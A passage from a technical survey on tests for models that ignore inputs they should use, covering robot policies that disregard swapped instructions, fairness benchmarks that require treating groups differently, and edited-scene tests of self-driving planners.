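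π0.5 behaved differently on Object. It did the newly instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. The instruction clearly affected it, but often by disrupting the action instead of redirecting it. A tester who measured only how often the original task succeeded would see a fall to 30% and might conclude that π0.5 usually follows instructions.

### A cue the robot never learned

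Xie and Alanwar suggest that a policy uses an instruction to the extent that the instruction adds information missing from the scene. To test this, they tried to make the instruction unnecessary in Goal by training a new policy on images with a small coloured square in one corner. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the square alone identified the task in every training image. If redundancy were enough to make a policy ignore the instruction, this policy should have followed the square.

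When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy trained with coloured squares followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task that matched the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes, so it had barely learned what the colours meant.

Xie and Alanwar think that the model's existing language abilities were already enough to fit the training data, so training did little to make it learn a second cue. Like the digit classifier that learned to use a single pixel and neglected the digit, the model relied on the cue that was easier to learn. But the squares were small and the training was fairly short, so a more prominent mark or longer training might have had a different result. The evidence linking redundancy to ignored instructions therefore still comes mainly from comparing a few sets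 of tasks that also differ in other ways.

### Newer policies and real robots

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran the swap test on four recent policies, including two that also learn from predicting future video. In Object scenes, the robot went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. The problem also appeared on real robots. In six scenes with several objects within reach, two of the policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, went for the original object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials, respectively.

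Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5, tested in simulation, completed the newly instructed task in 11.5% of trials and the original task in 69.5%. Xie and Alanwar found 28% and 30%. π0.5 mostly failed to follow the new instruction in both studies, but it completed the original task much more often in the first, perhaps because the studies used different fine-tuned versions or settings.

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) reversed the test by keeping the instruction fixed and changing the image. They trained a small policy on short movements in a stated direction, such as up or down. With the matching image, it moved in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. Without an image, this fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. With an image from a movement in the opposite direction, it fell to 35%, so the policy usually followed the image when the two conflicted. The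 conflicting image gives better evidence than the missing one, because removing the image might disrupt any policy.

### Sensitive to wording but not to meaning

Other experiments seem to show the opposite problem, because small changes of wording can ruin a robot's performance. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026), π0.5 turned on a stove in 100% of trials when the instruction was "switch on the stove" and in 2% when it was "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. Another policy's success rate was 44 points higher with "pepsi" than with "Pepsi". These policies therefore can't be ignoring their instructions completely.

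The same policy can be spuriously sensitive to paraphrases and still ignore a new target. This would happen if it treated an instruction as a familiar label for a routine, without linking each word to what it refers to. "Hot plate" would then fail because it doesn't match the label. An instruction that names another item could still trigger the routine that fits the scene, especially if most of the sentence is familiar.

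Jiang and colleagues' results fit this account. With the normal instruction, GR00T N1.7 completed 98.5% of the Object tasks. With a random, unrelated sentence instead, it completed 52.8%. When the instruction clearly asked for a different item, it completed the original task in 90.9% of trials. The unrelated sentence disrupted the original behaviour much more than the contradictory instruction did. The researchers could also identify the newly named item from the policies' internal activity, so the text had at least reached them.

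Testing only with nonsense instructions would therefore be misleading, because unfamiliar text can disrupt a policy just as black squares disrupt an image classifier.

Watts and Cui also compared tasks that π0.5 had practised during fine-tuning with tasks it had not. When they replaced the standard instructions with complicated rewordings, success on practised tasks fell from 97% to 47%. On unpractised tasks it was 52% with the standard wording and 48% with the complicated one, which was no measurable difference. In a separate test, they searched for small edits to the wording that changed the success rate. On practised tasks, 44% of the pairs they tried showed a significant difference of at least 18 points. On unpractised tasks only 5% did, about as many as chance could produce. The search favoured promising pairs, so 44% isn't the rate for ordinary rewordings. Watts and Cui suggest that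 the policy uses language only where training has taught it to. If so, its steady performance on unpractised tasks is another case of robustness that comes from ignoring the words.

### How much of the effect comes from the benchmark

These results depend largely on the choice of tasks. The same architecture follows 97% of swapped instructions in Goal and almost none in Object, so neither figure is a general rate of instruction following, and testing on only one set of tasks would be misleading.

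But the effect isn't just an artefact of testing, because a policy trained on Object-style data does pick up the wrong item when someone asks for another one. Robot data outside LIBERO often have this form too. Training methods also matter, since π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT responded differently to the same conflicts. Even the high score on Goal is limited evidence of understanding, because the robot only has to choose among ten instructions it practised in that scene. A better test would name familiar objects in new combinations and use several wordings for each.

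Researchers have begun to change the policies as well as the tests. *When Vision Overrides Language* compares a policy's planned action with one from a version that isn't given the instruction, then amplifies the difference. Lian and colleagues add a training objective that rewards actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it is from the image alone. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks that look different from the training data, this raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. But a policy can succeed more often without following instructions any better. To show that the training fixed the omission, the retrained policy would also have to pick up the dressing when "soup" is replaced with "dressing" in the instruction.

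## Fairness tests in which groups should be treated differently

Fairness tests usually change a person's stated race, sex or religion and expect the model's answer to stay the same. They can catch a model that uses this information when it shouldn't, but not one that ignores it when the right answer depends on it.

### Swapping a group label

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Their test swaps one identity word for another and requires the two scores to differ by no more than a small margin ε:

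|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

One attempted repair, called blindness, replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. Two sentences that differ only in their identity words then become the same input, so a blind classifier passes the test perfectly, however bad its ratings are.

Blindness to group terms also forces a model to give equal scores to sentences that should score differently. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult online, but "That's so straight" isn't. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and try to avoid them, mainly by focusing on comments that people had rated non-toxic. That makes sense when testing whether a model reacts to group terms it should ignore, but it discards the pairs that could show a model ignoring a difference that matters.

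For many questions, the answer should not change with a person's group. In the larger of their two studies of pain care, Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex, and no difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A model that ignored the patient's race would do equally well, and ignoring race is not a flaw when the patient has a broken leg.

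### Counterfactual fairness

The swap test is a simplified version of an older idea. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Formally,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the group, X the person's other recorded features, U the background facts that group membership doesn't affect, and Ŷ the model's output. The arrow means setting the group to a particular value and letting everything that depends on it change too, whereas the swap test changes only the group label.

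That distinction can reverse a fairness test's result. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers. Let U be a driver's aggressiveness, let A be 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and let the preference for red be X = U + A. Suppose two drivers both have U = 1, but only one is in the group. They are equally risky, but the one in the group has X = 2 and the other has X = 1. An insurer that sets prices by X alone doesn't use race, but it overcharges the group member. If it uses X − A, which equals U, it charges both the same.

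The swap test changes the first driver's A from 1 to 0 and keeps the car the same. The blind insurer passes because its price stays at 2, while the fair insurer fails because its price rises from 1 to 2.

The full definition requires a causal model of what else would have been different, and people can reasonably disagree about that. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone has to choose which alternative worlds to consider. Garg and colleagues mention a deeper objection, that if race is a social construct, changing a person's race while keeping the rest of their life the same may make little sense. Swapping words in a text at least avoids that problem.

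Even the full definition of counterfactual fairness can require groups to be treated too similarly. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, shows that an algorithm that satisfies it also satisfies demographic parity, which means every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) notes that enforcing equal rates in medicine may lead a model to ignore relevant clinical features that are associated with race.

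### When the label should matter

The US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer about it is wrong. In medicine, a widely used formula for creatinine clearance multiplies the result by 0.85 for women. If a man's clearance is 34 mL/min, a woman of the same age, weight and creatinine level has a clearance of about 29. The dosing rule for tramadol requires a lower dose below 30, so it changes her dose but not his. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations by language models, lists a missing sex multiplier among the errors its grader looks for.

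Some medical tests allow for differences between groups that are clinically justified. *CLIMB* (2024) separates sex-neutral cases from sex-specific ones. Swapping the patient's sex should give a bias score of zero on the neutral cases and a negative score on the sex-specific ones. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses "counterfactual sensitivity" for any change in a model's urgency rating and reserves "potential bias" for changes that have no clinical justification.

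People make this kind of omission too. *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases* (Khan and Vaidean, 2026) reports that leaflets on preventing heart disease often leave out important differences between the sexes. Khan and Vaidean had GPT-4 rewrite seven leaflets for a 55-year-old man or woman. They conclude that the rewriting made the leaflets more sex-specific but may have perpetuated gender biases.

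### A benchmark with both kinds of question

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classed 32 as built on treating groups alike. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them the same. The answers depend on facts or law in four *descriptive* sets and on a stated value in four *normative* sets.

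| Question set | What it asks | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Which of two countries has a larger share of a religion | Population figures |
| Occupation | Which group is overrepresented in a US occupation | Labour statistics |
| Law | When employers and others may treat groups differently | US law at the end of 2024 |
| Asylum | Which religious group has a stronger claim to US asylum | Data on government discrimination |
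| Harmful assumptions | Which assumption about two people is more harmful | Assumptions that fit a stereotype do more harm |
| Offensive phrases | Which of two phrases is more harmful | The same value, applied to marginalised groups |
| Affirmative action | Whether to raise a group's share of an occupation | Past discrimination in employment needs correcting |
| Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid a costume or get a paid role | Exploiting a culture for material gain is harmful |

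For the law questions, an author with legal training collected 66 situations from case law, and the researchers reworded each about 15 times. In one, a shop bans all headwear. The shop may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable allowance for a hijab.

The two halves of a set are not always closely matched. In the affirmative-action set, every occupation that calls for extra effort pays well above the median wage, and every occupation that doesn't pays below it. A model could therefore score well by reacting to pay and ignoring each group's share of the jobs. A stricter test would state those shares in the question and change only them, keeping the occupation the same. In the offensive-phrases set, the two halves come from different collections of text, so a model could also score well by picking up on differences between the collections.

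### DiffAware and CtxtAware

Every question has three possible answers, so each set of 2,000 produces six counts:

| | Model chooses group 1 | Model chooses group 2 | Model treats both the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 is correct** | A | B | C |
| **Equal treatment is correct** | D | E | F |

Wang and colleagues define two scores:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware is the share of correct answers among questions that call for a distinction. CtxtAware falls when a model also distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike. Four imaginary models show how the scores behave:

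| Model | A | B | C | D + E | F | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never distinguishes | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |
| Always distinguishes, with the right group where there is one | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Distinguishes ten times, always correctly | 10 | 0 | 990 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Knows when to distinguish but guesses the group | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 |

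The model that always distinguishes has a perfect DiffAware score, and the one that hardly ever does has a perfect CtxtAware score, so neither score is enough alone. The first two models are both right on exactly half of all questions, so overall accuracy can't tell them apart.

CtxtAware leaves out B, so it doesn't penalise choosing the wrong group, as the last model shows. DiffAware does penalise this, but counts that error the same as ignoring the difference. The most direct measure for an omission test is C / (A + B + C), the share of these questions on which the model wrongly treats the groups alike.

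### What the models did

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored between 0.95 and 1 on two earlier fairness benchmarks, but seldom exceeded 0.75 on either of the new scores, DiffAware and CtxtAware. Models with better general knowledge tended to score higher on CtxtAware, but not on DiffAware.

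The researchers then added four published "debiasing" prompts to three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. Some factual answers also changed, as when a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said after the prompt that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because the prompts made models less willing to deny asylum to both groups.

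Some of these failures are expected. One of the four prompts told the model that it was "NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics" and asked for the answer it would give about an anonymous person, so a model that obeys has to treat the groups alike. The milder prompts, which asked only for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes, give better evidence that models confuse avoiding bias with ignoring differences.

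Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised DiffAware on the normative questions, but CtxtAware generally fell, because the models also began to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

### Missing ability or unused ability

A low DiffAware score could mean that a model can't recognise the relevant difference, or that it can recognise it but answers as if all groups were alike. In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* They suggest that when a judgement about fairness is hard, a model falls back on the easier rule of treating all groups equally.

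To discourage that shortcut, they split the task into two stages. In the first, the model reads two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberty and one about arranging inequalities to benefit the least advantaged, and then says whether group membership is relevant by answering "liberty" or "difference". In the second, it answers the question itself.

They tested the two-stage method on ten models and the four normative sets, and compared it with four others: asking directly, debiasing prompts, giving the principles without the separate stages, and showing two solved examples from the same set. The two-stage method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set. The table shows results averaged over the ten models. For the last two columns, they replaced the model's first-stage answer with the correct label or its opposite.

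| Question set | Direct | Two-stage | Correct label supplied | Opposite label supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| Offensive phrases | 24% | 53% | 53% | 49% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 86% | 52% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 57% | 37% |

Whether the label was right made little difference on the first two sets. Qwen3-8B even did better on the offensive phrases with the opposite label (11.2%) than with the correct one (4.9%). Recognising that a difference matters therefore explains little of the gain on these sets.

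On the other two sets the label did matter, but the models were bad at choosing it. Five of the ten answered "difference" to every affirmative-action question, including the 1,000 for which equal treatment was correct. DiffAware rose by 28 percentage points on this set, but average accuracy over all 2,000 questions stayed at 55%. Accuracy rose by 11 and 12 points on the first two sets but barely changed on cultural appropriation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say the shortcut has moved from the decision to the first stage.

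Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) had found a similar bias in *DART*. They asked models only whether a correct answer required recognising a group difference. Llama-3-8B answered yes for 88.6% of questions, although yes was correct for only 50.2%, so a "yes" from such a model does not show that it has recognised a difference.

GLM-5.1, a large Chinese model, provides the strongest evidence of unused ability. When asked directly about affirmative action, it was right on 12% of the questions that called for extra effort and about 98% of those that didn't, which is consistent with a default to equal treatment. With two stages, it was right on 79% and about 63%, and its overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. GPT-5.6-Luna already distinguished between groups too often when asked directly, and its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52% with two stages.

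Not all models default to equal treatment. Judging by the published scores, four of the smaller models never chose equal treatment in their direct answers to the thousand harmful-assumption questions that required it.

### Switching off neurons

Zhang and colleagues also looked for neurons linked to the two principles in seven models. They gave each model the same question with the correct label and with the opposite one, and recorded which neurons responded most differently. Then they switched off the 100 neurons in each layer most strongly linked to one principle and had the model answer the affirmative-action questions with the correct label.

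Switching off the "difference" neurons lowered DiffAware by an average of 14.2 percentage points, and switching off the "equal treatment" neurons lowered accuracy on the questions that required equal treatment by 20.4 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered these scores by only 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively.

The chosen neurons clearly affect the answers. But the researchers found them by changing a label in the prompt, so the neurons may represent the instruction "apply this principle" rather than the model's own recognition of a difference between groups. In the cancer-drug study, GPT-4o followed whatever conclusion the prompt attributed to it, which created a similar ambiguity.

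In a further measurement without any label, the equal-treatment neurons were the more active set on over 70% of questions in six of the seven models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were more active on 1,963 of 2,000 questions. Yet this model chose one group over the other at least 60% of the time when it answered the affirmative-action questions directly, so the activity of these neurons poorly predicts what the model will answer.

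Zhang and colleagues left out the descriptive questions because a model may answer them wrongly if it doesn't know the facts. Results from Pan and colleagues support that concern. After they trained Llama-3-8B to judge when differences matter, its accuracy rose from 52% to 97% on normative questions but only from 49% to 65% on descriptive ones. The training questions came from the same benchmark, so the 97% may partly reflect patterns in how the questions were written. To tell whether a model lacks a fact or fails to use it, a tester can first ask for the fact alone, such as the share of Christians in Togo, and then count only the descriptive questions where the model knows the fact.

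### Disagreement about the right answer

All these scores assume that the benchmark's answers are correct, which many people would dispute for the affirmative-action questions. Wang and colleagues, citing Rawls, argue that treating groups equally when their starting points are unequal preserves the effects of past discrimination. Others believe that people should be judged as individuals, and that using race to allocate help is unfair even when the aim is to correct an injustice. By that standard, "no effort is needed for either group" would be correct every time, and the model that never distinguishes between groups would score 100%.

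Wang and colleagues accept that people may hold other values. They advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose and not to average across them. They note that US law has moved towards treating groups alike, citing the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. They argue that this doesn't necessarily rule out algorithms that recognise differences.

This complicates the claim about unused ability. The direct questions don't say which value to apply, so a model that answers "neither group" may be applying a different standard rather than overlooking a difference. The two-stage prompt supplies Rawls's principles. On affirmative action, supplying them without the separate stages raised average DiffAware from 57% to 68%, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model which standard to use. An unchanged answer on a normative test is much better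 evidence of an omission if the question states the standard.

Descriptive questions have firmer answers, but those answers can change too. *From Scores to Steps* includes race among the adjustments that a medical formula may require. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* counts justifying the inclusion of race in an estimate of kidney function as bias. A model trained on older textbooks could therefore pass one test and fail the other with the same answer. For sex differences, *A Guide for the Inclusion of Sex and Gender Considerations* offers clinical guideline writers a workable rule, which is to give separate recommendations when the evidence shows a clinically meaningful and biologically plausible difference.

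Experts may still apply such rules differently. For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) wrote 84 pairs of questions about seriously ill patients who differed in ethnicity, age or diagnosis. Three palliative-care doctors judged whether the ideal answers should differ within each pair. All three said no for 67 pairs, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. About nine in ten judgements were "no", so the doctors would often have agreed by chance, and the low figure means that they seldom picked the same pairs as needing different answers. A fairness test that expects no change can use the 67 pairs, but an omission test needs pairs that experts agree should get different answers.

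## Driving: edited scenes, simulation and failures on the road

Developers test a driving planner, the software that decides where a self-driving car goes next, in two main ways. In *open-loop* testing, they give the planner a recorded moment from a human's drive and measure how far its plan for the next few seconds is from the path the human took. The car never follows the plan, and the planner starts the next moment from the human's position. In *closed-loop* testing, usually in a simulator, the car follows the plan, so a small mistake changes what the planner sees next and can lead to a crash.

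A planner can do well in open-loop tests without using its cameras. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, in which removing the perception input left the scores almost unchanged. The scores depend mainly on *ego status*, information about the car's own motion. A car travelling at 36 km/h will usually be about 30 m further on after three seconds, whatever surrounds it. Suppose a planner that ignores pedestrians is 0.8 m off in 98 of 100 clips and 6 m off in the other two, where a pedestrian makes the human driver brake. Its average error is still only 0.9 m. Ego status can even reveal the pedestrian, because the driver may already be braking when the clip starts.

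Guo and colleagues saw something similar in SparseDrive, a planner trained on nuScenes. They made it ignore the objects that most affected its plans, about two per frame, including some vehicles directly ahead. The average error rose only from 0.89 to 0.99 m, and the collision rate from 0% to 0.16%.

Closed-loop tests better reveal the consequences of an omission, but they make poor counterfactual pairs. Once the car brakes in only one run, the runs also differ in its speed, its position and perhaps the traffic around it. A tester can attribute the first difference to the edited factor, but not every later difference.

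### Hazards added to real scenes

In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) added hazards to nuScenes scenes, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a collapsed road surface. The human driver's recorded path can't serve as the right answer because it may run through the new hazard. Slowing down, stopping or driving around the hazard may all be acceptable. The test therefore checked only whether the planned path kept clear of the hazard.

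They defined 21 types of hazard and had a vision-language model judge which would fit each of 850 scenes. It accepted 3,446 of the 17,850 combinations. An image editor then added the hazards to the camera views, and a model reviewed the results, which left 3,181 pairs. People inspected 168 of these and accepted 163. For each pair, another program marked a four-sided region on the ground that the car must not enter, though for hazards such as a red light this region does not mark an object.

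Seven planners received both versions of each scene, with the same navigation command and history. The *unsafe rate* is the share of edited scenes in which the planned path enters the marked region. The clearance score also penalises passing too close:

clearance score = average of [0 if the path enters the region, otherwise min(d / d_safe, 1)]

Here d is the smallest distance between the car and the region, and d_safe is the required distance. If the car must stay 2 m away, a path that passes at 1 m scores 0.5. The *path shift* is the average distance between matching points on the paths planned with and without the hazard.

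| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance score | Average path shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m |

Dividing the clearance score by the share of paths that stayed out of the region gives the average clearance of those paths, which is 96% of the full score for ST-P3 and 57% for OmniDrive. So when ST-P3 avoided a hazard it usually left enough room, while OmniDrive often didn't.

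A shift in the path doesn't mean the car is safe. Impromptu VLA's paths moved furthest, but ST-P3 had a lower unsafe rate with a smaller shift. The measure ignores direction, so speeding up towards a pedestrian counts as much as slowing down. For every planner, most of the shift was along the road rather than sideways, but the averages don't show whether the planned paths became shorter or longer. The shifts are small compared with an emergency stop. A car that brakes steadily from 36 km/h to a standstill over three seconds is about 5 m behind its original plan on average, and 15 m behind at the end.

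The shift may not be a response to the hazard. Testing this would require a harmless edit, such as using the same editor to add a parked bicycle of similar size on the pavement. The paper's main text describes no such control. If the bicycle also moved the paths by 1.5 m, there would be little evidence that most of the planners had detected the hazards.

The unsafe rate also lacks a baseline, because Luo and colleagues don't report how often the original paths crossed the same regions. If 95% of them did, an unsafe rate of 80% would mean that the hazards reduced crossings by 15 percentage points. If 80% did, the hazards would have had no net effect.

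Neither gap makes the planners' failures acceptable, since a path through a pedestrian is unsafe whatever produced it. But such a path isn't necessarily an omission failure. Luo and colleagues show examples in which some paths hardly moved, some moved in the wrong direction or not far enough, and some avoided the hazard but passed too close. The paper doesn't count these separately. To count the omission failures, a tester could also make a benign edit to each scene, then count the paths that entered the region and moved no more than they did after the benign edit.

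The scores also varied little with the type of hazard. AutoVLA's clearance score was between 9.6% and 12.9% in all six groups of hazards, from sudden pedestrians to damaged road surfaces. Such similar scores would be odd if AutoVLA recognised some hazards and missed others, but they fit a planner that mostly drives as if the hazard were not there. The test setup may also have contributed. If the unchanged history included earlier camera frames, the hazard was missing from those frames, and a planner that combines several frames might reasonably give it less weight.

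Luo and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to choose among five driving strategies. It chose an acceptable one 51.9% of the time, and 70.7% when another model first gave it a note about the hazard. The note also recommended a strategy, so the model may have followed that advice, as GPT-4o did in the cancer-drug study. The improvement therefore doesn't establish that the model could already see the hazard but didn't use it.

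### Cones without a sign, and a sign without cones

A simulator allows cleaner edits. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) presents a planner that uses a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. The driving simulator CARLA supplies the list, which includes each object's type, position and speed. A tester can delete an object without leaving any visual trace. If the planner ignores a listed object, it can't be because a camera missed it.

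A construction site in the CARLA driving simulator has a warning sign with cones behind it. When the researchers removed the cones and left the sign in the car's lane, the planner didn't react to the sign. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane or the side of the road, the planner still changed its path as if its own lane were blocked. The planner had learned a fixed response to cones rather than learning that objects in its lane are obstacles, and this shortcut caused both kinds of error.

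Removing the sign alone would have been a poor test, because the cones are enough reason to change lanes. The planner had learned only one of two cues that always appeared together in training, as had the digit classifier that relied on a single pixel.

In closed-loop tests, PlanT 2.0 nevertheless scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, which was the best result among learned planners. On another set, Longest6 v2, it scored 74.7, slightly above the rule-based program it had learned to imitate. A closed-loop test can't reveal that a planner ignores the sign if every construction site on its routes has cones. A version trained without a map of the road layout scored 93.3 on Bench2Drive, so those routes hardly tested whether planners use the map either. On the official validation routes, which average 12.4 km, PlanT 2.0 scored only 28.6, against 61.6 for the rule-based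 program.

Some omissions appeared only when the car was in particular positions. The planner correctly waited when there was an obstacle ahead and oncoming traffic. But when the researchers rotated the car on the spot, the planned speed jumped at around 10 to 15 degrees in all four scenes they tried, although the oncoming traffic was still there. The rule-based program had begun to steer out only when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to treat a turned car as a sign that it could go. Tests that added oncoming traffic only while the car pointed straight ahead would have missed this failure.

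In another test, the planner responded to an obstacle, but not enough. As the researchers moved the car closer to the obstacle, the car needed to change lanes more sharply. The planner kept to the gentler lane change it had learned, and its path hit the obstacle.

These tests explain individual failures well, but most use only a few hand-picked scenes, so they don't measure how common the failures are. The failures may also be specific to CARLA and to the program that PlanT 2.0 imitated.

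### Rules for how driving should change

Metamorphic relations let testers automate such edits. In driving, a typical rule is that adding a pedestrian ahead must make the car slow down.

Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, used language models to derive rules like this from German and Californian traffic law. Each rule has three parts, for example:

- Given that the car approaches an intersection,
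- when the tester adds a red light at the roadside,
- then the car should slow down.

Three experts reviewed the rules and agreed with more than 93% of them. A vision-language model then described each recorded scene, and another program picked a rule that fit the scene. An image editor made the change, and a video generator turned the edited picture into a short clip.

The editing was much less reliable than the rules. Only 40.7% of the German clips and 47.9% of the Californian ones passed automatic checks. Most of the others failed because the intended change wasn't properly visible. Nine rules written by experts had the same problem, and 50.4% of the German clips and 38.8% of the Californian ones passed. If an edit fails to add a visible red light, a car that keeps its speed is not evidence that the model ignores red lights.

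Liang and colleagues tested six fairly simple networks that predict speed and steering from camera images. The networks broke the rules in 9% to 28% of cases, depending on the network and country. To pass a slow-down test, a network's predicted speed after the edit had to fall below a limit based on how much the six networks' predictions varied. The limit allows for some noise, but it doesn't show how much one network's predicted speed changes after a benign edit. The video generator redraws the whole scene, so a network might slow down because of the redrawing and pass without responding to the red light.

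Fifteen drivers also judged whether the predicted driving was reasonable in 118 of the valid pairs:

| | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw no violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule violated** | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| **Rule satisfied** | 19.0% | 36.9% |

Rules and drivers agreed 66.2% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Drivers saw no violation in about a third of the cases the rules reported, and the rules missed about two fifths of the violations drivers saw. In one false alarm, the network kept its speed when snow was added to the scene, and drivers thought that was fine. In one missed violation, the network slowed down for a red light but didn't stop. The rule required only a lower speed, so it couldn't detect a response that was too small.

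Testers can also use such rules to find out what a software update has changed, which matters here because an update can make a car ignore something it used to respond to. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) search for scenes and edits where one version breaks a rule much more severely than another. Their program keeps a collection of scenes and a collection of edits, combines them, and creates variations of the most successful ones. In CARLA, it found more distinct, severe differences between versions of a driving system than simpler searches did.

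### Objects that can matter and objects that do

The methods so far need someone, or a rule, to specify what should matter. Guo and colleagues estimate it from physics. For each object that a planner has detected, they calculate

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence, π measures how much the object overlaps the corridor the car can drive in, τ rises as a collision gets closer in time, and ω weights the type of object, with a higher value for pedestrians, for example. A car braking directly ahead gets a high ρ, and a mailbox beside the road gets one near zero.

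They also measure each object's influence, I, by removing it from the planner's internal list of objects and recording how much the plan changes. They divide this by the largest change that any single removal causes in the scene. The basic form of their score for spurious sensitivity is

I × (1 − ρ)

The full method never flags an object whose ρ is 0.6 or more. The test used 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner deliberately programmed to brake for mailboxes. The mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and an average ρ of 0.06, which gives a score of 0.79. Of the objects the full method flagged, 95% were truly spurious, compared with 34% for a method that used influence alone.

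Reversing the formula would turn it into a search for omissions:

ρ × (1 − I)

A pedestrian with a ρ of 0.82 and an influence of 0.05 would score 0.78, making them a good candidate for closer testing. Guo and colleagues don't calculate this score, and it would need several safeguards. In the earlier left-turn example, removing either of the two cars alone changes nothing, so both would look ignored. A car ahead moving at a steady speed may also have a high ρ, although the plan could be the same without it. A pedestrian the detector missed would have no score, because the method starts from the planner's own detections.

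Dividing by the largest change also means that some object gets an influence of 1 because of noise, even if the planner ignores everything. An omission test should therefore compare the size of the change, in metres, with a required change.

Physical criteria also miss some things that matter. A school bus stopped in the opposite lanes has a ρ close to zero because it is outside the car's corridor and not moving, but in many places a driver must stop for it. The original score could flag a planner that correctly waits for the bus, and the reversed score would miss one that drives past.

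Guo and colleagues examined SparseDrive on 81 frames. Physically relevant objects had an average influence of 0.046 on the plan, measured as a relative change, and irrelevant ones 0.005. This suggests that the planner generally uses the right objects, but some relevant objects could still have no influence. Guo and colleagues also stress that the most influential irrelevant object in a frame averaged 0.048, as much as a typical relevant one. This exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it compares the highest of many values with an average.

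The paper also has a separate measure, the *Causal Response Index*, that is closer to an omission test. It is how often the plan moves in the required direction when a relevant object is changed, for example by making the car ahead brake. The four artificial planners scored between 0.63 and 0.69. Making them ignore all highly influential objects, in an attempt to remove spurious sensitivity, created omissions and lowered the scores to between 0.10 and 0.27. Even a tiny movement in the right direction counts as a full success, and the paper reports the index only for the artificial planners, not for SparseDrive.

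Their stability measure deletes the objects with a low ρ and gives a score of 1 if the plan stays the same. A repair that makes the planner ignore every object with a low ρ therefore scores exactly 1.00, because the test deletes objects that the planner no longer receives. The repair would get the same score even if ρ were wrong and some of those objects mattered.

Guo and colleagues therefore developed a test that adds a new irrelevant object instead. The same repair still scored 0.99, but it did so by hiding 67% of all objects. Their own method hid 13% and scored 0.97. A planner that receives no objects is perfectly stable, so a repair also has to pass a test like the Causal Response Index. The relevant objects for that test have to be chosen independently of the formula that guided the repair.

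### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

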